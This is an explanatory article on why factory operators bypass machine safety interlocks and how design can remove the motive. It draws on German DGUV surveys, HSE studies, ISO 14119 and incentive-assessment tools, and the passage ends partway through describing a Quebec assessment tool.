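# Why operators bypass safety interlocks, and designs that remove the reason to

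## What interlocks do and what counts as bypassing them

A safety interlock is a device that lets a machine run only while a set condition is met, most often that a door or cover is shut. It is one kind of safeguard, which is any guard, device or automatic function that protects people or equipment from harm. Interlocks protect workers at lathes, saws and printing presses, and larger systems built on the same idea shut down chemical plants and nuclear reactors when something goes wrong. Bypassing a safeguard means making it ineffective by removing, bridging, disabling or going around it, and people can often do this to interlocks. Most who bypass them want to get a job done and mean no harm.

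### Guards and protective devices

The simplest safeguard is a fixed guard, a cover that bolts over moving parts and comes off only with a tool. It suits parts that nobody needs to touch in normal work. Britain's workplace regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), treats it as the normal solution, but says in *Chemical manufacturer fined £100,000 after employee injured by conveyor machinery* (2026) that an interlocking guard may be needed instead where workers need routine access.

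A computer-controlled lathe is a good example of routine access. The machine grips a piece of metal in a chuck, spins it fast and moves cutting tools against it, producing sharp metal chips called swarf. A cabinet with a sliding front door encloses all this. The operator has to open the door to load each new piece, measure the finished one and clear out the swarf, perhaps dozens of times in a shift. A bolted cover would be impractical, so the door has an interlock.

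In a common arrangement, the door carries a shaped metal tongue and the frame of the machine carries a switch. Shutting the door pushes the tongue into the switch, which closes an electrical contact and sends a signal to the control system. The chuck can turn only while the control system receives that signal. Opening the door pulls the tongue out and breaks the signal. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2024) defines an interlocking guard as one that prevents the hazardous parts from operating until it is closed and triggers a stop command if it is opened while they are moving.

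A heavy chuck keeps turning for a while after a stop command, and some machinery takes far longer to stop. WorkSafe New Zealand's *Sawmill sentencing again shows need for machine guarding* (2026) describes a sawmill drum that could keep turning for about 15 minutes after someone switched off the power. A worker doing maintenance touched it and lost his middle finger and part of his ring finger. Designers add guard locking to such machines, which keeps the door locked shut until the danger has passed, so people have to wait every time they want to open it.

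Other safeguards don't use a door. A light curtain is a row of light beams across an opening, and the machine stops when a hand or body breaks one. A two-hand control makes the operator press two buttons at once, so that neither hand can be in the machine when it closes. A pressure mat stops the machine when someone steps on it. In refineries and power stations, the danger often comes from pressure or temperature, and the typical protection is a trip, an automatic shutdown that starts when a measured value leaves its permitted range.

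### Forms of bypass

On the lathe, someone can remove the door switch altogether, or bridge it by adding an electrical connection so that the control system receives the "door shut" signal even when the door is open. They can also leave a spare tongue in the switch, which holds it closed while the real door is open. On some machines, a person with access to the control system can switch off the interlock function there, with no visible change to the outside of the machine. Going round a safeguard, for instance by reaching past the edge of a guard, leaves every part of it intact and working.

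Machinery standards call this "defeat". ISO defines "defeat in a reasonably foreseeable manner" as an action, by hand or with readily available objects, that makes an interlocking device inoperative or bypasses it, so that someone uses the machine in a way its designer did not intend or without the necessary protective measures. ISO's examples of such objects include coins, string, adhesive tape, and the screwdrivers and wrenches that people already need for the machine. Spare actuators also count (an actuator is the part, like the tongue on the lathe door, that works the switch). Because these methods are considered foreseeable, designers ought to expect them.

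ISO's definition of defeat also allows for legitimate work with a guard open. A lathe maker may provide a special operating mode in which a trained person can turn the chuck slowly with the door open, under some other protection. The door interlock does nothing in that mode, but using the mode isn't defeat, because the designer intended it and the worker is still protected.

In an authorised bypass, a procedure permits someone to disable a safeguard for a stated purpose under stated conditions. For example, a technician who has to test a pressure sensor on a boiler might block its trip for an hour under a written permit while a colleague watches the gauge. The same act without the permit and the colleague is an unauthorised bypass.

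Breaking a rule can still count as a violation when a manager approves it. Jones, Phipps and Ashcroft (2018), in *Understanding procedural violations using Safety-I and Safety-II*, interviewed 24 community pharmacy staff about rules they had broken. One pharmacist had given a patient a controlled drug by mistake, and the area manager said not to report it because the patient was unharmed and the report meant a lot of paperwork. The researchers still classed the failure to report as a violation. A written plan does not guarantee that a bypass is safe either. Before the 1986 Chernobyl accident, the plan for the test the operators were running called for disconnecting the reactor's emergency core cooling system.

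A safeguard can also fail without being bypassed. In HRreview's *Lapsed inspection regime costs company £25,000*, a metal press crushed a worker's head because a faulty interlock did not detect the open door. The danger to the worker is the same as if someone had blocked the switch, but inspection and repair will fix a fault and do little about a bypass that somebody wants.

### Errors and violations

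The psychologist James Reason introduced the usual terms for this difference. In *Violations and the Varieties of Rule-related Behaviour*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*, he traces his interest in it to Chernobyl, where one operator accidentally let the reactor's power fall too low and others then deliberately departed from the operating procedures. It seemed wrong to Reason to use the same word for both.

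HSE's *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999), guidance for managers, uses the same division. An error is an unintended action or decision that departs from an accepted standard and leads to an undesirable outcome. Errors include slips (doing something other than what one planned, such as pressing the wrong button on a lathe), lapses (forgetting a step, such as taking a tool out of the chuck) and mistakes (doing the wrong thing in the belief that it is right, such as choosing the wrong cutting speed for the metal). A violation is a deliberate deviation from a rule or procedure, as when an operator who knows what the door switch is for blocks it to watch the cut.

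*Bending the rules* (2016), a paper on managing violations, also counts unintentional breaches as violations. HSE's narrower sense is more useful for interlocks, because which remedies could work depends on whether the breach was intentional. Clearer labels and checklists help people who slip or forget, but not someone who understands the label and bypasses the interlock anyway.

There is some evidence that errors and violations are different. In *Errors and violations on the roads*, Reason, Manstead and colleagues (1990) asked 520 drivers how often they did various wrong things at the wheel. The answers fell into three groups, which the researchers called violations, dangerous errors and relatively harmless lapses. Violations declined with age but errors did not, and men of all ages reported more violations than women. The study relied on drivers' own reports, and driving differs from machining,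 so it supports the distinction without showing much about who bypasses machine guards.

Violations and errors often occur together in accidents. *Engineering firm prosecuted for guard interlock failings*, a trade-press report, describes an experienced machinist who reached into a computer-controlled milling machine with a stick to clear swarf. His hand slipped onto the rotating cutter, which almost severed his index finger. HSE found that the interlock on the access door had been dismantled and deliberately disabled for at least two years. Disabling the interlock was the violation, and the slip was the error. Reason argues that a violation need not hurt anyone by itself, but that the errors people make while violating can kill them. A bypass removes the protection against the next slip, which may be years away, and that is one reason a bypassed machine can seem safe to its users.

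### Four types of violation

Writers on the subject usually sort violations as routine, situational, optimising or exceptional.

A routine violation has become a group's normal way of working. Reason compares it to the muddy track people wear across a park's grass when the paved path is longer. On the lathe, a whole shift works with the door switch blocked, and newcomers learn the job that way. HSE notes that new workers may not realise this is not the correct way.

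In a situational violation, the job or its conditions make the rule very hard to follow. HSE describes a steel erector who fell 20 metres to his death. His employer had provided harnesses, but there was nothing to fix them to. Reason's example comes from British Rail, whose rule book forbade shunters to stand between wagons while an engine was pushing them together. Some coupling shackles were too short to connect except when the wagons met and squeezed the buffers, so the only immediate way to join those wagons was to break the rule. In the last years of British Rail, several shunters a year died between the buffers.

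Reason's explanation of such cases also applies, to some extent, outside railways. After each accident, somebody adds a prohibition to the rule book. The permitted actions become fewer while the work still requires about the same ones, so eventually a necessary action is prohibited. An interlock can create the same conflict immediately if its designer never considered a task that the operator can do only with the door open.

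Optimising violations serve some goal other than the task, such as excitement or relief from boredom. Reason mentions ships' officers who sail closer than they should to an approaching vessel to show off their handling. This is the least settled of the four types. HSE's guidance leaves it out, and Jones and colleagues extend it to people who test the limits of a system they find too restrictive, a motive close to an ordinary wish to work faster.

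Exceptional violations are rare and happen when something has already gone wrong. A person breaks a rule to solve a new problem, knowing there is a risk but wrongly judging it worth taking. HSE's example is again Chernobyl, where operators and engineers should have abandoned their test when the power dropped but kept improvising to save it.

Jones and colleagues sorted the 31 violations their interviewees described into 14 routine, eight situational, five exceptional and four optimising. This is a small set of volunteered stories from pharmacies, so it cannot show how common each type is among people who bypass machine guards. A violation can also change type over time. Reason observes that people may first break a rule because they see no other way to do the job, then keep breaking it because they find the forbidden way easier.

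### Why people bypass

Interlocks are hard to bypass by accident. Somebody has to find tape or a spare actuator, fit it, and often leave it in place, so bypassing is normally a violation with a purpose. According to HSE, most violations come from a desire to carry out the job despite the constraints on it, and sabotage is very rare. Its list of design features that make violations more likely includes awkward postures, slow controls, equipment that takes too long to respond, difficulty getting in and out, and frequent false alarms. Each of these gives the operator an incentive to bypass the safeguard, because working without it saves time, is more comfortable, or sometimes makes the task possible at all.

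Overriding an interlock is not always a deliberate violation. In Gordons LLP's *Manufacturer fined after employee’s fingers severed in machinery* (2026), a law firm's summary of an HSE case, a worker overrode an interlock on a printing machine by lifting the guard, and the rollers drew in her fingers. HSE found that her employer had neither maintained the machine nor trained its staff suitably on it. If she did not know what the guard did, her act was nearer to a mistake than to a violation. In other cases, a colleague may have bypassed the interlock long before the person who gets hurt uses the machine.

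A bypass can be a violation without being wrong. When the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in 1988, the emergency procedure sent people to the galley, which lay in the path of a later fireball, and most of those who obeyed died. Divers who ignored the procedure and climbed down were among the survivors. Rules can be bad, and a worker who breaks one may have seen something the rule's author missed. But bypassing an interlock removes the worker's protection from the machine, even if he is right about the rule.

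### Removing the means and removing the motive

Designers can stop people bypassing a safeguard by making the bypass difficult or by removing the motive. On the lathe, the first could mean fitting a coded actuator, which is made to operate a particular switch. ISO grades these actuators by the number of possible codes, from fewer than ten at the low level to more than 1,000 at the high level. A high-level spare from another machine is unlikely to work. If the operator blocks the switch because he cannot see the cut, a better window or a camera might remove the motive. If he has to align a part with the door open, the maker can provide a special operating mode for that.

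Removing one means of bypassing an interlock leaves the incentive in place. An operator who can no longer trick the switch but still loses ten minutes an hour to the door has a strong motive to find another way round, and operators know their machines well. Penalties have much the same limit, since they discourage bypassing without making the permitted way of working any better. Reason therefore thinks the task is less to deter violations than to increase the benefits of complying, with procedures that describe the quickest workable way to do the job. *Bending the rules* similarly concludes that most violations can be prevented, either by changing the rules or by avoiding the problem.

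There is still a case for making interlocks harder to defeat. A better window won't deter an operator who likes to show that he can work without a door, and some hazards are bad enough that nobody should be able to reach them with a strip of tape. The 2024 edition of ISO 14119 includes both approaches. Its chapter on the subject is titled "Design to minimize the motivation to defeat", and it lists measures that make defeat harder later, as additional ones. Starting with motivation is harder for the designer, who can choose a coded switch from a catalogue but can remove a motive only by knowing what operators gain from an open door, and during which tasks.

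## How often machine guards are bypassed, and during which tasks

Accident statistics give little information about which safeguards people bypass and during which tasks. Germany's accident insurers, for example, count injuries at machines, but their figures do not show whether somebody had blocked a door switch beforehand. Researchers have therefore asked people who work in factories or inspect them. The most detailed numbers come from two German surveys, from 2004 and 2020–2022. A small British study looked at computer-controlled machine tools.

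### How the researchers collected their figures

Germany's statutory accident insurers pay for workplace injuries and inspect the companies they insure. Their federation, then called HVBG, is now DGUV, the German Social Accident Insurance. *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen* (Apfeld, Huelke et al., 2006) describes the insurers' first study of how often people bypass safeguards, and why. An exact count would have meant inspecting about 133,000 metalworking companies and seeing every machine as it was normally used. The researchers thought this would cost too much, so they used two questionnaires instead.

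The expert questionnaire took a few minutes to complete and asked for opinions. In spring and summer 2004, training centres and inspection services gave it to people who worked in or inspected metalworking companies, and 940 forms came back. About 65% came from inspectors or company safety specialists, and the rest from other course participants, some of them managers.

Inspectors filled in the much longer machine questionnaire when they found a bypassed safeguard on a routine visit or when somebody at the company told them about one. It covered 202 machines and recorded how someone had bypassed each one, for which tasks and to what benefit. These cases cannot show how common bypassing is, because inspectors filled in no forms for machines with intact safeguards. They can illustrate what a bypass typically looks like, although the researchers warn that inspectors will have spotted a blocked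 switch more easily than a change in the software.

The later survey had no machine questionnaire. According to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, published in 2024, its researchers advertised a 16-question survey at trade fairs and seminars, in journals and on social media. Of the 839 people who answered, nearly 70% were safety professionals. Respondents chose to take part, and people who had just found a bypassed guard were probably more likely to do so. The 2004 respondents received their questionnaires at a course or at work, so that bias should be smaller, but they weren't a random sample either.

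### How many safeguards and machines

On average, the 2004 experts thought that 14% of the safeguards on machines were out of action permanently and 23% temporarily, just under 37% in all. Their estimates varied widely. The study's annexes, which DGUV also publishes, give a standard deviation of 14.5 percentage points for the permanent share, slightly more than the average itself. Since an estimate can't go below zero, many experts must have put the share very low and some far higher. With around 900 answers, the average has a standard error of only half a point, but the experts could still be wrong about the true share.

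Inspectors gave higher estimates than company safety specialists, 38% against 32% in total. Either group could be wrong, since inspectors see many plants only briefly and may remember the bad ones, while company specialists know one plant well but workers can hide a bypass from them. In 90% of the cases on the machine questionnaire, the bypass was quick to undo.

People often quote the 37% without making clear what it is a share of. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), an article in a German newsletter on safety standards, gives it as a share of protective devices, which matches the question the experts answered. The press release that DGUV's predecessor issued about the study says that at least 37% of stationary industrial machines are affected. The two shares can be very different. If a workshop has ten lathes with four safeguards each, and operators have blocked the door switch on five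 of them, they have bypassed 12.5% of the safeguards but half of the machines are affected. The press release's "at least" is defensible if all machines have about the same number of safeguards, because the share of machines affected then can't be smaller than the share of safeguards bypassed. But no expert estimated the share of machines in 2004.

DGUV reports that respondents to the 2020–2022 survey estimated, on average, that 27.2% of machines had a bypassed safeguard. The safeguard was permanently bypassed on 10% of machines, and on 17.2% it was bypassed only for certain tasks and then restored. A permanent bypass is more dangerous because it also exposes people who don't know about it. Among the 202 machines in the earlier study, about 5% of operators did not know they were working on a bypassed one.

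The estimates of 37% and 27.2%, made about 16 years apart, are not directly comparable because the first is a share of safeguards and the second a share of machines, and they cover different industries. The 2004 experts came from metalworking, while the later respondents came from all kinds of industry. In wood and metal processing alone, the later estimate was 39.6% of machines, against 22.4% in the chemical and raw materials industries and 23.6% in energy, textiles, electrical goods and media products. Bypassing may still have fallen, because one blocked switch is enough for a machine to count, so 39.6% of machines could correspond to a much smaller share of safeguards than the earlier 37%. Among the later respondents, 57.3% believed that people bypassed fewer machines than ten years before, and 18.5% believed they bypassed more. However, most of these respondents work in accident prevention,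 and they relied on memory for the comparison.

Apfeld and colleagues include an interview with Winfried Kumm, who was responsible for safety at Audi's Neckarsulm plant. From his experience there, Kumm thought even the original estimate was too high. He assumed that people at the plant bypassed safeguards too, but he knew of only a few cases, with causes similar to those in the study. Audi may well have been better than average, since it had the staff to investigate each case and did not punish workers who reported one. Kumm may also have heard about only some of the bypasses.

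The evidence on injuries is weaker still. The 2004 experts attributed about a quarter of machine accidents to bypassing, with a standard deviation nearly as large as the average. Inspectors recorded 27 accidents and 13 near misses among the 202 bypassed machines, but Apfeld and colleagues say that bypassing was not necessarily the only cause, and they had no comparable machines with intact safeguards. In the later survey, 25.7% of respondents knew of at least one accident due to bypassing in the companies they worked for or supervised. This is not an accident rate, because respondents with longer careers in larger plants have had more chances to see an accident.

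EUROGIP's *Germany* (2022), a French news item about the later survey, puts injuries from bypassing at about 10,000 a year, but none of the survey's 16 questions asked for a number of injuries. The figure probably comes from applying the experts' estimate of a quarter to the insurers' accident statistics, as DGUV's *Manipulation von Schutzeinrichtungen* (2021) appears to do for its own annual figure. If so, it is no more reliable than that estimate.

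### Which safeguards, and how

People most often bypass the safeguards they have to open. Inspectors recorded 279 bypassed safeguards on the 202 machines. Of these, 117 were electromechanical position switches, the kind of door switch described earlier for the lathe, and 31 were guard-locking devices. Another 101 were fixed covers, fences and screens. The rest included nine two-hand controls, four light barriers and one light curtain.

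Respondents in 2020–2022 ranked the types of safeguard in the same order. 45.4% said that people bypass movable guards frequently or permanently, compared with 32.1% for fixed guards and 14.9% for devices such as light barriers, two-hand controls and pressure mats. According to DGUV, this is because people find these devices less of a hindrance. A light barrier does nothing until somebody reaches through it, so an operator who doesn't need to reach in hardly notices it. But neither survey recorded how many safeguards of each type the factories had. If most machines have a door switch and few have a light curtain, inspectors will find more bypassed door switches even if operators dislike both equally.

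Bypassing a door switch is usually easy. People had to make or buy something, such as a key or a tool, for only about a quarter of the machines. The most common method was to unscrew the separate actuator from the door and leave it plugged into the switch. The next most common was to bridge the switch with another object. The job took about 12 minutes on average, though some people spent up to three hours. Makers of position switches privately told the researchers that they sold noticeably more actuators than switches. Some of the extra actuators must replace broken ones, but others may be used for bypassing, since an intact switch needs only one.

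### Which tasks

Both groups of German experts associated bypassing with jobs that interrupt normal production. In 2004, respondents picked the three tasks, from a list of 15, that they thought most often led to it. Clearing a fault on the machine came first, with 45% of respondents, followed by set-up and adjustment (40%), clearing a fault in the flow of work (35%), and changing tools or converting the machine for a different product (30%). Only 15% picked automatic running, when the machine runs its program by itself. In 2020–2022, 63.3% named troubleshooting and fault clearance, 52.1% set-up and adjustment, and 51.1% repair. In all these jobs, people often need to see or control a movement precisely. A setter aligning a tool wants to watch the tip approach the metal, and someone looking for the cause of a jam may need to see the machine jam again.

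On the forms for the 202 machines, set-up was again among the tasks with the most bypassing, but automatic running was level with it, and 100 of the machines had a bypass that applied during automatic running. This is partly because the categories overlap, since many faults occur during automatic running and operators clear them there. Also, in 69% of cases where someone had bypassed a safeguard for a particular job, they had not restored it for automatic running, even though this would usually have been quick. An operator may therefore block the door switch for ten minutes of set-up and then run production for weeks without it, so most of the exposure comes after the task that prompted the bypass.

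Some of these machines offered no safe way to do the job, but Apfeld and colleagues give inconsistent figures for how many. In their overview, they report that around 30 to 40% of the machines bypassed for automatic running or set-up had no safe solution. In their technical chapter, they report that 60 of the 100 machines bypassed during automatic running lacked one, as did 63 of the 82 bypassed in other modes. The discrepancy may come from the questionnaire, which asked inspectors to tick the tasks for which a safe method existed. An empty box could mean that there was none or that the inspector had not answered. If they counted every empty box as a missing solution in the technical chapter, its figures are too high. Even on the lower figure, about a third of these operators had to choose between bypassing a safeguard and not doing the job as the company expected.

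In the researchers' example, an automatic lathe operator sometimes wants to smooth a part with emery cloth while it turns, or bring a tool up until it just scratches the surface, to find its exact position. The lathe had a set-up mode for working with the door open, but it limited the speed too much for either job to work properly, so operators did them in automatic mode with the safeguard bypassed. On paper, this lathe would count as having a safe solution. Frank Schuhmann, who was responsible for safety at the toolmaker Meissner, told the researchers that the occasional bypasses on enclosed milling machines happened during set-up, on machines without the special operating modes that allow set-up with the door open.

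On the remaining machines, the maker had provided a workable method, but operators bypassed the safeguards anyway. Among these lathes and milling machines, the main complaint was that the safeguard slowed the work. For machining centres, which are milling machines that can change their own tools, it was poor visibility. The researchers doubted this complaint because cutting fluid and flying chips hide the workpiece whether the door is open or shut. That may be true when a machine is cutting at full speed, but the fluid can be off while someone tests a program or checks a tool, and an operator may still prefer an open door to a dirty window.

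The researchers asked the experts an open question about why people bypass safeguards and received 1,605 reasons. The most common was saving time (353), followed by convenience (238) and time or performance pressure (226). Only 179 answers concerned ignoring, underestimating or not knowing the danger. The experts were describing other people's motives, and some of what they called convenience may reflect badly designed guards. Still, the answers about what the 202 operators themselves gained were similar. About a quarter mentioned faster work or higher output, about as many mentioned being able to see the process, and just over 9% said that the work was impossible without the bypass.

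British findings point the same way. HSE commissioned its own laboratory to study why operators bypass interlocks on computer-controlled machine tools and how widespread this is. HSE's *Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks* names four activities that people in its sample associated with bypassing:

- setting up the machine
- proving, which means running a new program for the first time to check it
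- clearing swarf
- deburring, which means removing the sharp edges that cutting leaves on a part

Managers, supervisors and operators all regarded bypassing as normal. In the sample, it was most common on "semi-CNC" machines, which combine computer control with a good deal of manual work. This fits the German finding that bypassing is associated with manual intervention. The study also recommended better visibility. *Why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks*, a trade summary, mentions video cameras and guards that resist damage so that operators can still see through them.

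This study was small, and Procter describes it as qualitative in *How to design machine guards to deter defeating of interlocks*. HSE itself says the findings may not generalise to British engineering, so the study provides no British percentage to compare with the German ones. Apfeld writes in *Schutzeinrichtungen an Maschinen*, a later book chapter, that other countries have also quantified the problem.

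The findings about which tasks lead to bypassing seem more reliable than the estimates of how common it is. A respondent can name a task from the cases he has seen, but to estimate a percentage he also has to know about all the machines whose guards were not bypassed. The three studies also agree about set-up, despite using different methods in two countries. They agree less on repair, which came low on the experts' list in 2004 and close to the top in 2020–2022. The later questionnaire grouped the tasks more broadly, which may explain the difference.

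### How dangerous operators think it is

The questionnaire included a danger rating for the bypass on each of the 202 machines, from 1 (very low) to 6 (very high). Inspectors and safety specialists gave an average rating of 4.23, and operators gave 2.53. More than half of the inspectors and specialists chose one of the top two ratings, compared with 9% of the operators. Over 80% of the operators did not feel unsafe at the machine.

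Apfeld and colleagues treat the inspectors' rating as roughly correct and conclude that operators underestimate the danger. They argue that someone who works at a bypassed machine every day and rarely sees anything go wrong comes to regard it as harmless. This may well be true, but the evidence has two weaknesses.

One is the scale, which ran from 1 for no injury or a very slight one to 6 for death or permanent disability. It rated how severe an accident would be and left out how likely it was. An inspector and an operator could therefore agree on all the facts about an open press and still rate it differently. The inspector could reasonably choose 6, while the operator, if he has used the press for years without an accident, might choose 2 because he is thinking about the odds.

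The other weakness is how the inspectors collected the answers. According to the annexes from DGUV, they completed only about 31% of the forms on site and the rest afterwards. If the operator was not available, the instructions on the form were to enter their own estimate of his answers. Some of the "operators' ratings" may therefore be inspectors' estimates, and the researchers don't say how many. Estimates from an inspector who already thought operators careless would have made the gap look wider.

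Only 3% of operators called bypassing a sporting challenge, so optimising violations, which people commit for excitement, seem to be rare at these machines. Operators might not admit to such a motive, though 29% did agree that they gladly accepted the higher risk and were brave.

### What managers know and tolerate

In 2004, the experts estimated that 34% of companies tolerate bypassing. *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006), an English article on the study, mislabels this number in its table as a share of accidents. Among the companies with the 202 bypassed machines, almost 60% tolerated bypassing, or more than 70% when the researchers counted only the operators' answers. These figures are higher partly because this group included only companies where somebody had bypassed a safeguard.

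In 14% of cases, the company or colleagues not only tolerated bypassing the safeguard but expected the operator to do it, and 83% of operators thought that bypassing benefited the company. An operator who believes this will see little conflict between bypassing and doing his job well.

In the later survey, 50.7% of respondents said that a superior had known about a bypass in a company they worked for or supervised, and 16.9% gave a clear no. The question was whether this had ever happened, so the figure doesn't show what share of bypasses superiors know about. DGUV treats the companies in the first group as ones that tolerate bypassing, which goes too far because a foreman who found a blocked switch and had it repaired the same day would also have known about it.

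With that caution, the two groups of companies differ considerably:

| Respondents' estimates | Superior knew or tolerated it | Not tolerated |
|---|---|---|
| Machines with a bypassed safeguard | 33% | 22.9% |
| Machines bypassed permanently | 10.9% | 5.7% |
| Companies with an accident due to bypassing | 36.8% | 17.9% |

DGUV takes this as evidence that managers strongly influence safety. They probably do have an influence, since a manager who says nothing about a taped switch has in effect approved it. The gap is also wider, in relative terms, for permanent bypasses than for bypasses overall, and managers have more chances to notice permanent ones. But this is a correlation between two answers by the same person, and it could have other causes. If a company has bought machines that cannot be set up with the door shut, its managers may tolerate bypassing because production would otherwise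 stop. In that case the machines cause both the bypassing and the tolerance. A superior is also more likely to have come across a bypassed machine in a plant that has many of them.

Company size could also explain part of the difference. In companies with fewer than 50 employees, 59.1% of respondents said that a superior had known, compared with 45% in large companies. Small companies also had more bypassed machines, 37.1% against 23.1%, and only 34% of them considered bypassing when buying machinery, against 65.2% of large ones. In the earlier study, tolerance was also higher in smaller companies, at about 86% in those with fewer than 250 employees and 56% in larger ones. Neither study separated the effect of size from that of management. The later survey's figures on company size also contain at least one mistake. DGUV says that all the respondents who found bypassing acceptable, 18.6%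 of the total, came from companies with fewer than 50 employees, but only 14% of respondents came from such companies.

Machine manufacturers' staff sometimes condone bypassing too. In the later survey, 21.3% of respondents had seen a manufacturer's employees bypass safeguards at the customer's site, mostly during installation, test runs and commissioning. Some reported that the fitters had explained how to do it, or that the machine had arrived with a substitute actuator. In the earlier study, inspectors found that the manufacturer's service staff had shown the customer how to bypass the safeguard on 19 of the 202 machines, and that in ten cases the machine came with the means to do it, such as a code or a key.

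## How the decision to bypass is made and becomes routine

An operator who blocks a door switch saves a little time on every shift but takes a small chance of a serious injury. Much of the writing on machine safety treats the decision to bypass as weighing that gain against that risk. In the trade-magazine column *Evaluating the incentive to defeat protective devices*, the Canadian engineer Tomei (2012) states the assumption behind this view, that workers are rational and so would not defeat a protective device unless they had something to gain.

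### The comparison as a formula

One way to write the comparison is

$G = B - pH - qS - E$

Every amount is for one shift and in minutes of the operator's time:

- *G* is the net gain from bypassing. If it is above zero, the operator bypasses.
- *B* is the benefit: the time he saves, plus any gain in ease, such as a better view. To count ease in minutes, ask how much time he would give up to have it.
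- *p* is the chance, as he sees it, that the bypass will injure him during the shift, and *H* is the harm from that injury.
- *q* is the chance, as he sees it, that someone will catch and punish him during the shift, and *S* is the penalty.
- *E* is the effort of bypassing, spread over all the shifts for which the bypass stays in place.

Multiplying a chance by a loss gives an expected loss. A 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 500 minutes counts as half a minute.

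In an invented example, an operator opens the door of his lathe 40 times a shift and loses 45 seconds each time, mostly waiting for the chuck to stop, for a total of 30 minutes. He puts the chance of injury with the switch blocked at 1 in 50,000 per shift, and an injury would be as bad for him as losing 100,000 minutes, about ten months of work. The expected loss is 2 minutes. He thinks he has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a penalty equivalent to losing 500 minutes, about a day's pay, which adds 0.5 minutes. Blocking the switch takes him 12 minutes, the average in the German study of 202 machines, and it stays blocked for 240 shifts, roughly a year. That adds 0.05 minutes per shift, for a total expected loss of 2.55 minutes.

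| Case | *B* | *pH* | *qS* | *E* | *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 openings a shift | 30 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 27.45 |
| He judges injury ten times likelier | 30 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 9.45 |
| He judges punishment ten times likelier | 30 | 2 | 5 | 0.05 | 22.95 |
| Bypassing takes ten times the effort | 30 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 27 |
| Two openings a shift | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.05 | −1.05 |

With these numbers, the decision depends almost entirely on the benefit. The operator breaks even at between three and four openings a shift, and above that he is better off with the switch blocked. If the wait were only three seconds per opening, 40 openings would add two minutes and he would gain nothing by bypassing.

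Persuading the operator that the machine is dangerous does less. He would have to think an injury almost 15 times more likely than he does now before he left the switch alone. An operator who accepted the German inspectors' view of the danger might still tape the switch. Punishment has the same difficulty. If the penalty stayed at a day's pay, he would have to expect to be caught about once every 18 shifts before he stopped.

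The effort of bypassing barely matters at 40 openings a shift, but it does matter when the benefit is small. At four openings a shift, bypassing gains the operator only 0.45 minutes, and ten times the effort cancels that gain exactly. DGUV's *Risk assessment of machinery* (2025), a guide for manufacturers, similarly warns that where bypassing takes little time or material, people may do it even if the incentive is low.

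The result for two openings is less certain than it looks, because I kept the loss from injury at 2 minutes even though the operator opens the door far less often.

That is reasonable if the danger comes from running the chuck behind an open door all shift, since a part can fly out. If the danger comes only from reaching in, two openings carry a twentieth of the risk, and bypassing changes from a loss to a gain of 0.85 minutes (51 seconds), though few people would bother to tape a switch for that.

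If an operator cannot do the job at all with the door shut, the benefit of bypassing the interlock is being able to do the job. That is hard to count in minutes, and only a very large *p* or *q* would outweigh it. The formula also includes only the losses the operator considers, so it includes the danger a blocked switch poses to the person on the next shift only if he cares about it.

Once the bypass is in place, restoring the switch takes effort and brings back the waiting, so the operator has a reason to leave it blocked after the task that prompted the bypass. In most of the German cases, the switch stayed blocked.

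### Scoring the incentive on a real machine

A machine designer can work out what an operator would gain from an open door, but has little influence over *p* or *S*, which nobody can measure for a real operator. DGUV's Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (IFA) developed a method for working out this gain, one of several tools that followed the 2004 survey, according to IFA's *The defeating of protective devices on machines* (2015). ISO included the method in Annex H of the 2013 edition of its standard on interlocking devices, and Annex G now covers the topic. The annex is informative, meaning that it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

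The method uses a table, and Pilz's *Stop manipulation* (2020), a poster from a maker of safety equipment, shows its layout. Each row is a task, such as a test run, removing swarf or changing a workpiece. The assessor marks the operating modes in which people do the task, then answers two yes-or-no questions: do these modes permit the task, and can someone do it without defeating the safeguard? Eleven columns follow, one for each benefit that working without the safeguard might bring:

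- easier or more convenient work
- faster work or higher output
- flexibility, for example to handle larger workpieces
- higher precision
- better visibility
- better audibility
- less physical effort
- less travel
- greater freedom of movement
- a better flow of movement
- fewer interruptions

The assessor rates each benefit as none (0), minor (+) or substantial (++), and can add columns for others.

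In IFA's *A new app* (2018), a "no" to either of the two questions means that the machine is not safe, however the assessor has rated the benefits. For the German lathe whose set-up mode ran too slowly for smoothing a part with emery cloth, an assessor who knew that operators did this job would answer "no" to the second question and could stop there. For clearing swarf, the answer might be "yes", with a ++ for speed and a + for fewer interruptions. The machine would then pass both questions, but the designer should still look for a better safeguard, because IFA treats even the most minor benefit as a sign of an incentive to bypass.

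The combined effect of several small benefits is less clear. Tomei, who lists nearly the same eleven benefits as questions, recommends scoring each one and also looking at the total, because a task's benefits might add up to a strong incentive to bypass even if none of them is large.

The IFA table covers only *B* in the formula. This suits a designer, who doesn't know the foreman or the factory, but it means the table can't show whether anyone will actually bypass the safeguard. The table is also limited to tasks the assessor has thought of. A designer who has never seen anyone hold emery cloth against a turning part will leave out that task, and the lathe will look fine. IFA's *MaSeM*, a web version of the method, is meant only for people who know how the machine works in operation, and DGUV recommends involving the future operators.

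### The Quebec tool

Haghighi, Chinniah and Jocelyn, researchers in Montreal, wanted a method for factories that already own their machines, where managers and working conditions can also be assessed. They first reviewed the literature and collected 72 incentives to bypass, which they sorted into five groups: ergonomics, productivity, behaviour, the machine or its safeguards, and corporate climate. For example, reduced visibility is an ergonomic incentive, while managers ordering or ignoring bypassing belongs to corporate climate.

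In *A holistic assessment tool to estimate the probability of bypassing safeguards* (2019), Haghighi, Jocelyn and Chinniah turned the list into a spreadsheet and tried it on five accident reports. *Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* (2020) describes their later tests of it in factories.

The list includes factors that affect every term of the formula. Safeguards that slow production increase *B*. Operators who feel safe without the safeguard have a low *p*, and *q* is low when bosses cannot detect the bypass. Easy access to the necessary tools reduces *E*. Other entries, such as stress, habit and pressure from experienced colleagues, are harder to assign to a term. A few, such as forgetting to use the safeguard, are not motives.

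A safety specialist enters a machine, an activity and a safeguard, and records whether workers bypass it now, might do so in future, or have no incentive to. The specialist then rates each of the 72 incentives as having no effect, a slight effect or a significant one. The spreadsheet gives one of four probability levels:

- High: workers already bypass the safeguard, and at least half of the incentives present have a significant effect.
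- Significant: workers already bypass it, but fewer than half do.
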